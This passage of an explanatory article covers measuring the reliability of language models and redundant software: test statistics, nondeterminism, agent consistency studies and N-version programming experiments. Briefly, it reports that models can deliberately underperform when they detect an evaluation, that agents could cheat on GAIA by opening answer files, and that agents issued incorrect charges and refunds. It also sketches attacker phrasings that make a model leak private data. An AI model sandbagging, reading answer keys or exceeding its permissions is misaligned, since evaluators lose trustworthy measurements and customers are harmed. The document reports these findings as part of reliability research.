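Combining several program versions doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation then depends on how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and engineers might take this as evidence of independence.

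### When trials are cheap

Both papers concern systems that run continuously, but Butler and Finelli point out that systems with infrequent inputs can be tested faster. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. Many uses of language models are more like this case than like flight control. A company can run a year's worth of requests through a model overnight, so testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for many tasks.

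*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) is a newsletter article in which Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject. They agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the testing equipment works and judges results correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The claim that testing can support depends on the system and on the evidence people can practically collect.

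Testers can also choose more of their trials from the inputs where errors are likely. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems and found that the errors clustered. In three cases, a single value in the problem accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's errors. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, repeatedly made mistakes when calculating 2/7 of a number, for instance giving 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The researchers therefore sampled the error-prone values more often and corrected for the oversampling afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

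The correction weights each error by its category's share of the work divided by that category's share of the test. If foreign invoices make up 1% of the work but half of the test, each error on a foreign invoice counts as 0.02 errors (0.01/0.5) and each error on a domestic one as 1.98 (0.99/0.5). The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the error rate in use, but the rare cases now contribute far more information. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling to get an equally precise estimate. The method has to find some errors before it can concentrate on them, so it would help less with a model whose errors are so rare that nobody has seen one. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few errors.

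For conventional software, a partial proof of correctness can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program proved correct on all inputs except a region with probability w. The program's total failure rate is w times the failure rate inside the region. If w is one in a million, about 3,000 error-free trials inside the region support a total rate of one in a billion, while sampling alone would need three billion trials. This could help with the ordinary code around a language model, but nobody has comparable proofs about the model's free-text answers.

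### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three doesn't cover requests that the test could not have included. A company might test its invoice reader on 30,000 domestic invoices without an error and then open a branch where one invoice in five is in a foreign currency. If the model misreads half of those, the branch's error rate will be 10%. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another, and saw no way to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another.

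Dependence between trials can make a small test look large. Running 300 requests 100 times each produces 30,000 answers. If all are right, sampling variation probably causes few errors on those requests. But if the model always fails on 1% of requests, a random selection of 300 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. For errors that recur on every run, the 30,000 answers therefore support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 100 requests, not 1 in 10,000. A test also supports a weaker claim than its size suggests when a developer corrects the prompt after each error and repeats the same test until it passes, because the final run no longer uses fresh requests.

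An attacker chooses requests deliberately rather than drawing them from P. If one phrasing in a million makes a model reveal private data, ordinary users may never use it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. Because outputs are sampled, an attacker can also get a rare output by repeating a request. An output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such attacks from their measures of agent reliability.

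Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a test that finds no harmful outputs should change beliefs about the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about 7% of their earlier value. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 77%, so the same result is much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones.

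A deliberate attack can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts if it succeeds much more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. An attack that succeeds equally often on both provides no evidence. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

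Finally, a provider may change the weights, the hidden instructions or the software behind an unchanged model name, so that earlier trials describe a system the customer no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar problem with repairs, which can introduce new faults. Evidence from before a repair carries over only if there is good reason to think the repair did no harm. A customer can repeat a few hundred test questions every week to detect a large deterioration. But by the rule of three, 300 answers without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%, so the test could easily miss a rise from 1 error in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

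### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting errors requires a *test oracle*, an independent way to tell whether an output is right. For arithmetic, a calculator is enough. If an expert needs five minutes to judge a summary of a medical record, 30,000 summaries take 2,500 hours, and the expert will make mistakes too. Software engineers call the difficulty of judging outputs the oracle problem. A ready-made test suite doesn't solve the problem, because the suite can also be wrong.

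A common substitute is a second model that acts as judge. If the judge catches only a share s of the errors, a test of n trials in which it flags no errors supports an upper limit of 3/(sn) on the error rate, instead of 3/n. With s at 60%, 30,000 trials support a limit of 1 in 6,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's mistakes on a small set of outputs that people have labelled, then adjusting the pass mark on the large set. This works best when errors are fairly common. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 human-labelled outputs contains about one wrong answer, too few to estimate s.

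Metamorphic testing doesn't require knowing the right answer. The tester makes a change to the input that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it has that effect. For example, adding €10 to one line of an invoice should raise the total before tax by €10, and changing only an applicant's name should not affect a loan decision.

Rabanser and colleagues mention a pair of requests that suits a worked example: "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". A customer-service agent should leave the account in the same state after either. Imagine that the tester resets the account before each run and gets these results:

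| Request | Subscription cancelled | Subscription only paused |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my subscription" | 90 of 100 runs | 10 of 100 runs |
| "End my plan" | 60 of 100 runs | 40 of 100 runs |

If the tester runs each request once, the outcomes differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Some of this is ordinary sampling variation, since two runs of the first request alone differ 18% of the time. A tester who sees a difference therefore cannot tell whether the wording caused it.

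Whenever two outcomes differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the average error rate over the two requests must be at least half of 42%, or 21%. The tester can calculate this lower limit without knowing which outcome is right. If cancelling is right, the actual average is 25%. The test gives no upper limit, because an agent that wrongly paused the subscription every time would pass perfectly. The test also depends on the two requests meaning the same thing, which they don't for a customer who has both a magazine subscription and a telephone plan.

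### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use a set of questions with known answers to turn a model's uncertain scores into a guarantee. With 99 such questions, for example, the method scores each right answer by how implausible the model finds it and uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new question, it returns every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold. This set may contain several answers, and it includes the right one with a probability of at least 90%.

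The proof assumes only that the new question and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model does not need to be accurate or well calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions come from a different population or the provider changes the model.

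A free-text question to a language model has no fixed list of candidate answers. A developer can sample twenty answers and treat them as the candidates, but if all twenty are wrong, no threshold can put the right one into the set, so the ceiling of 1 − β applies here too. Developers may then have to accept a weaker guarantee or let the system abstain.

*Certified by Abstention* (2026) examines a rule of this second kind. The rule uses a program that scores a model's step-by-step working, and it either certifies that the error rate among the accepted answers is below a target or issues no certificate. The guarantee limits wrong certificates as a share of all runs, including those that issue no certificate. The paper notes that operators instead experience the share of *issued* certificates that are wrong, which can be much higher. If the limit is 10% and the rule issues a certificate in only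 20% of runs, up to half of the issued certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

In one of the paper's simulations, the difference hardly mattered because only 0.3% of the issued certificates were wrong. It mattered more when the system selected the best of 32 attempts. In three of the four cases where the rule issued certificates, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target, although the overall procedure stayed within its limit.

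A method can also meet an average guarantee while working badly for some groups of people. Suppose 95% of a clinic's patients have common conditions and 5% have rare ones. The set of suggested diagnoses includes the right one for 93% of the first group but only 33% of the second. The average is exactly 90%, so the method meets a 90% guarantee. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient and still keep its lists usefully short. The clinic can calibrate separately for each group if it knows in advance which group each patient belongs to, but it then needs enough past cases from each. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases with known diagnoses per group, and the clinic may not have that many for a rare disease.

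## Experiments that repeat the same task on the same model

Voting, metamorphic tests and certificates all depend on how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Researchers can measure this variation by sending the same request many times. The outputs often differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software does not choose tokens at random.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

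In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the engineer Horace He and his colleagues traced why the same prompt can produce different outputs. They sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

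The differences begin with rounding. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order of additions changes with the number of requests that the server handles together, known as the batch size. To keep all the cores of a graphics chip busy, the software splits long sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the order varies because the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but Horace He and his colleagues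 show that this is not the main cause. When they repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

Most of these rounding differences do not change the text, because the most likely token leads by a wide margin. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates everything that follows from a different text. Different outputs can still both be correct. At the first split in the Feynman texts, for example, both versions are true because Queens is part of New York City.

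To remove the variation, the researchers rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The change makes the software slower because it can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

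### What a reproducible output proves to an auditor

Suppose a bank's log contains a model's recommendation to refuse a loan. If the bank uses the slower, reproducible software, an auditor can rerun the logged request with the same weights. An exact match is good evidence that this model produced the text and that nobody altered it. With ordinary software, a mismatch would prove little, because a change in server load could explain it. The reproducible software also allows this check at temperatures above zero if the bank records the random seed, which lets the auditor repeat the same random draws.

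The bank has to preserve the hardware and software setup as well as the weights. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different graphics chip or software version may still change the results. If the model looked something up on the web, the log also has to include a copy of what it found. A bank that rents its model through an API depends on the provider for most of this.

An exact match doesn't show that the refusal was correct, or even that it was clearly the more probable output. If "refuse" has a probability of 51% and "approve" 49%, a reproducible system at temperature zero will refuse every time, so a hundred identical runs provide no more information than one. To find out how close the decision was, the auditor has to change something, for instance by raising the temperature or rewording the application.

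### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeatedly gave the same tasks to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two sets. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

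Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which don't offer this setting and ran with their providers' defaults. In separate runs, GPT-4o reworded the requests the way hurried people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. In others, tools failed with a probability of 20%, or data arrived in a changed format. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

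The study's score for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so it is 0.64 when p is 0.9. The chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of completing a task five times in a row and a 35% chance of completing it ten times in a row. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99.999%. A developer who counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds will therefore get a much higher success rate than a customer who needs all five to succeed.

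With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, depending on whether the runs split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Using so few runs also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are: an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average 0.71 instead of 0.64. An earlier version of the study understated consistency instead. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the updated results, explains that the old formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed.

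The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA, because the right answers were in a file that they could open and copies were on public websites. An agent that cheated would look both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked access to these answers before producing the results below. The best possible score is 1.

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
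| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar use of time, money and computing | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy retained when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy retained when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy retained after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

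The scores in the first row mean that if two of an agent's five runs on the same task are picked at random, one succeeds and the other fails about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. The agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied their order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare runs.

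Newer models were generally better calibrated, although most were still much too confident on τ-bench. An operator can't use calibration alone to decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 30% that failed. The sixth row of the table measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Newer models had improved on this measure on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

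All 15 agents lost more accuracy from rewording than from tool failures. The gap partly reflects the kind of failure the researchers introduced. An agent can often get past a time-out by trying again, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead it to a different web search, which changes every later step. On τ-bench, where fewer actions are possible, rewording reduced accuracy less for most of the leading models. The measure also compares only total accuracy, so an agent would still score a perfect 1 if rewording made it fail five tasks it had completed and complete five it had failed.

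The researchers' main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and a measure of stated confidence. Most agents already handle tool failures almost perfectly, so they have little room to improve there. Agents that fail consistently also score high on consistency, so the least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80 despite completing only 17% of its tasks.

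The more accurate agents were generally also more reliable overall, and the six most accurate of the 15 had the six highest reliability scores. The separate reliability measures support the researchers' conclusion better than the overall score does. Two agents with accuracies of 67% and 71% had outcome consistencies of 0.69 and 0.71, about the same as two agents that completed only 28% of their tasks.

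Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do in practice. They also tested each set with only one scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, and another scaffold might give different results. Some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, so runs at temperature zero may overestimate how reliable they would be in use. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules, and its judgements may be wrong. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

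### Using disagreement as a warning

Operators can also use variation between answers to find errors. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The operator samples several answers to one question, and a second model groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. If group c contains a share p_c of the answers, the semantic entropy is

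H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. Six answers of "Canberra" and four of "Sydney" give 0.97, and ten different birthdays give 3.3, the maximum for ten answers. The operator picks a threshold and withholds or checks answers when the entropy exceeds it. Ordinary entropy, calculated from the exact wording, would be high whenever a model phrased the same fact in many ways.

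The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It suits the birthday question, to which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. Low entropy rules out confabulations but not repeated errors, because ten samples of "Sydney" have an entropy of 0, just like ten correct ones. The errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent have zero entropy by definition.

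The method can also raise false alarms. Ten correct replies to "Name a river in France" may name ten rivers. A strict comparison would also put "Queens" and "New York City" in different groups as answers about Feynman's birthplace, though both are true, because being born in Queens implies being born in New York City but not the reverse.

Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. Jannik Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activations while it produces a single answer. Even a perfect probe would miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because their entropy is low. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model don't have. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence.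 A company can still take repeated samples and count how often each answer appears, but this is risky with an agent that issues refunds, because it could issue a refund on every attempt.

At a temperature of zero, a fully reproducible system gives the same answer every time, so its measured semantic entropy is always 0. An operator who wants both reproducibility and a useful entropy measurement has to produce the official answer reproducibly and take separate samples at a higher temperature to check it.

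### Hardware faults and ordinary wrong answers

Engineers can seldom locate the cause of an ordinary wrong answer from a language model, but sometimes the computer itself malfunctions. A high-energy particle or ageing silicon can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without any warning. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) deliberately flipped one bit per run in three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 sets of reasoning, language, mathematics and programming tasks. Some flips changed a stored weight and others changed an intermediate result. The models always chose the most likely token, so that the researchers could attribute any change in the output to the flipped bit.

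Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any set of tasks. Most flips did little damage because later steps of the calculation absorbed the disturbance. Flips in the last few layers, or while the model was producing its first token, did more harm. Flipping the top bit of the exponent was especially harmful, because it changes a number by a factor of 65,536 in the 16-bit format the researchers used. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, this reduced accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions to 63%, whereas flips elsewhere left it at 80% or more.

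Ordinary errors were much more common than errors caused by flipped bits. Phi-3.5-mini got 17% of a set of school mathematics problems wrong with no fault, and at most 20% wrong with a flipped bit in every run. Current models would get far fewer of these problems wrong. But real hardware doesn't flip a bit in every run, so such faults cause far fewer wrong answers in practice than in the experiment.

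The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Huang and colleagues had a model produce its first token twice and start again if the two tokens differed. This check detected 82% of the faults that reduced accuracy, and it delayed the first token by only about 3%. It works because a passing fault usually affects only one of the two calculations. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the stored record of the request, which both calculations used, so both produced the same wrong token. An ordinary repeated error also has a cause that both calculations share, but that cause is in the weights. If the weights make "Sydney" the most likely answer, the model will produce "Sydney" twice, and the comparison will not detect the error.

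The researchers also tried checksums, which are extra totals that should still match after a correct matrix multiplication. By protecting less than a third of this computation, they recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy. A checksum can confirm that the computer carried out the model's calculations correctly, but not that the resulting answer is right.

### Comparing models' mistakes with people's

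People also make some mistakes that vary from day to day and others that they repeat. But Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that people's mistakes are easier to anticipate. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models' errors, they write, occur at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, and the models are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The essay presents no measurements, but the later experiments allow a partial test of its claims.

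Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right was too strong for most of the agents in the Princeton study. An agent equally confident in its successes and failures would have scored 0.5 on telling the two apart. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, so the claim is nearly right for the weakest but not for the best. However, these agents were required to rate their own confidence. A customer who reads only the answer sees no rating, so a fluent wrong answer may look as confident as a right one.

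Errors are also much less random than the essay suggests. If an agent with 80% accuracy had the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would average about 0.49. The agent with that accuracy on Princeton's tracker scored 0.85, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. The other 14 agents also scored well above what random errors would give. Some of this clustering is what people would expect, since every model did worse on the GAIA questions that take more steps to solve.

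Other clusters are harder to predict, such as the errors that Kim and colleagues traced to single values in a mathematics problem. A teacher would expect a pupil who can't work out 2/7 of a number to struggle with other fractions too. Schneier and Sanders therefore seem right that human experience is a poor guide to where a model will fail, even though the failures cluster. Neither study sorted errors by topic or had people repeat the same tasks, so the comparison with human mistakes is indirect.

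Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person would find too annoying. This could help with errors that depend on the wording, which the Princeton results suggest are common. It is less promising for another weakness they describe, the tendency to guess familiar place names even when the question is about somewhere more obscure. A model that answers "Sydney" because the name is so common in its training text will probably do so however the user phrases the question.

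## Experiments that combine different models or program versions

Asking the same model again does little to correct an error that comes from its weights. A model with different weights might get the question right, so a majority of several models might outvote the error. N-version programming relied on the same hope, that programs written by different programmers could outvote one programmer's error. The best-known early test of it used students as the programmers.

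### Twenty-seven students, one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a Pascal program for the same task without discussing it with one another. The program reads the positions of up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition is that a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius.

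Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure on an input if any of a program's 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from the 28th program's.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation from their individual failure rates in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

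The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does after rounding. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment. Every shared fault they had analysed so far involved students from both universities.

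Two programs with the same fault don't necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one program fail on the same input in only eight cases. A vote can therefore hide a shared fault as long as the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson did not test voting in this paper, but its effect can be calculated from their counts of inputs on which two programs, three programs and so on failed together. The average program failed on 702 inputs per million. In an average group of three, two or more programs failed together on about 37 per million, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one input per million.

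Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than its later reputation. They wrote that N-version programming could be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, but that their result might not extend to other programs and did not mean the method never works. They still advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

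### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, which can write and run programs. They paired each of 23 models with one of five agent systems and asked each pair for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Among the rest, twelve attempts produced no usable file, five programs crashed and four gave wrong outputs.

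Of the 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
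| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 (reconstructed) |
| Failures of the average group of three | 37 (calculated) | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 (calculated) | about 0.3 (calculated) |

Most of the joint failures came from the same geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. For example, the nearly collinear points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

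The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems. In 81 of the pairs written in different languages, both programs used the same method and failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for two other conditions, which concern angles. The specification doesn't make clear which of two angles the program should compare with a limit, and the choice changes the result when the values are very close. The explanation is less convincing for the circles. Whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius is unambiguous, and nothing in the task suggests using a circumcircle. The agents' mistake looks more like the students' mistakes with angles, a plausible shortcut that fails in some cases.

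### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues also evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, counting a group as failing when at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs.

The paper doesn't print the failures of each program separately, but its totals allow a reconstruction. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and that two others share ten further inputs. Joint failures then occur on 419 + 10 = 429 inputs, as reported. Among the groups of three, 4,590 contain exactly two of the 18 programs and 816 contain three of them, which makes 5,406. Another 46 groups contain both of the programs that share the ten inputs. The average number of failures per group is therefore

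(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

This matches the published average to the second decimal, and the remaining 11,844 groups without failures also match the published number. The number of pairs with identical failures, 121, matches too if 16 of the 18 programs fail on those 419 inputs and no others. The breakdown is still an inference, but a very different one probably wouldn't fit all of these totals.

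On this reconstruction, the average program has 387 failures, of which about 230 are unique to it and 157 are shared with other programs. Voting removes all the unique failures but reduces the shared ones only to 131. Most of the unique failures come from a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average program would fail on 173 inputs and the average group of three on about 123. Much of the improvement that Ron and colleagues report therefore came from outvoting one program that more acceptance tests would probably have excluded.

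The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting would have helped the students more. The students' failures fell into many small clusters, usually of two to four of the 27 programs. Among the agents' programs, 18 of 48, or 37.5%, failed on the same inputs, the kind of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. If three of the 48 programs were drawn at random, their majority would be wrong on those inputs about 31% of the time, only slightly less often than a single program.

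Larger groups would have done better in this case. With five programs, the share of groups that fail on the 419 inputs drops to 27%. A vote among all 48 would have been right every time, because 27 of them were always right. But nobody could have known this in advance. If 30 of the agents had made the circumcircle mistake instead of 18, adding programs to the vote would have made the result worse.

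The comparison between students and agents has other weaknesses. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, perhaps because the subjects in 1986 were students. Ron and colleagues had each combination of agent, model and language write only one program, so they don't know how much the results would change on a second run. Knight and Leveson printed the specification with their paper, so the training data of some models may include it or discussions of it.

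### Twelve models on 224 programming problems

Because a single specification may be unusual, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They chose problems of intermediate difficulty because a problem that nearly every program passes, or nearly every program fails, provides little information about joint failures. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, using three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution.

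The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as the earlier experiments had used acceptance tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. Suppose two programs each fail three out of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average. If they fail the same three tests, they are three standard deviations above that average.

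On ordinary tests, the overlap between the average pair of models was two standard deviations above chance. It was more than three above on tests with extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted list. The calculation treats all tests within each category as equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects hard tests rather than special similarity between the models. The overlap makes a vote among the models less reliable whatever its cause.

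Nogueira and colleagues then measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or the majority of a group, passed every test for a problem. Single programs averaged 0.88, groups of three 0.90 and groups of five 0.91. (Of the programs that survived the screening, only 68% passed every test. The reliability figures give each problem equal weight, which may account for some of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.)

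To judge the 0.91 result, the researchers estimated how reliable the same programs would have been if they had failed independently. Groups of five achieved 0.44 of the gain expected under independence, which implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

| How the group was formed | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
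|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the largest difference and changing the prompt made almost none, so asking a model to be creative is a poor substitute for using a second model. The benefit also depended on which models were combined. Groups that mixed GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures and achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five versions. Groups that mixed two small models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did slightly worse than the average of their members.

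None of the combinations beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, the task was to decide how values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs made the same mistake, which was to use totals such as the size of the grid instead of the positions of the values. They still looked diverse, because they showed 16 different patterns of failure. On another problem, the shared fault was obvious from the tests, because many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

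The 16 patterns suggest that voting would help on the researchers' tests, because when programs fail on different tests, the correct ones can still outvote the wrong ones. The patterns are weaker evidence that voting would help on new inputs, some of which may trigger the common mistake in all 34 programs at once.

Contest problems are short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, since different models might misread a vague specification in the same way. Their selection of models is less favourable. It includes several small or older models and omits the largest leading systems, partly because of cost. The stronger models in the study had failures less like those of the others, so a group of current leading models might achieve more of the possible gain, though it would also have fewer errors left to remove.

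### Pairs with a safe way out

Some systems don't need a majority because they can respond safely when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could continue the flight by other means. Such a system gives a dangerous output only if both programs are wrong in the same way.

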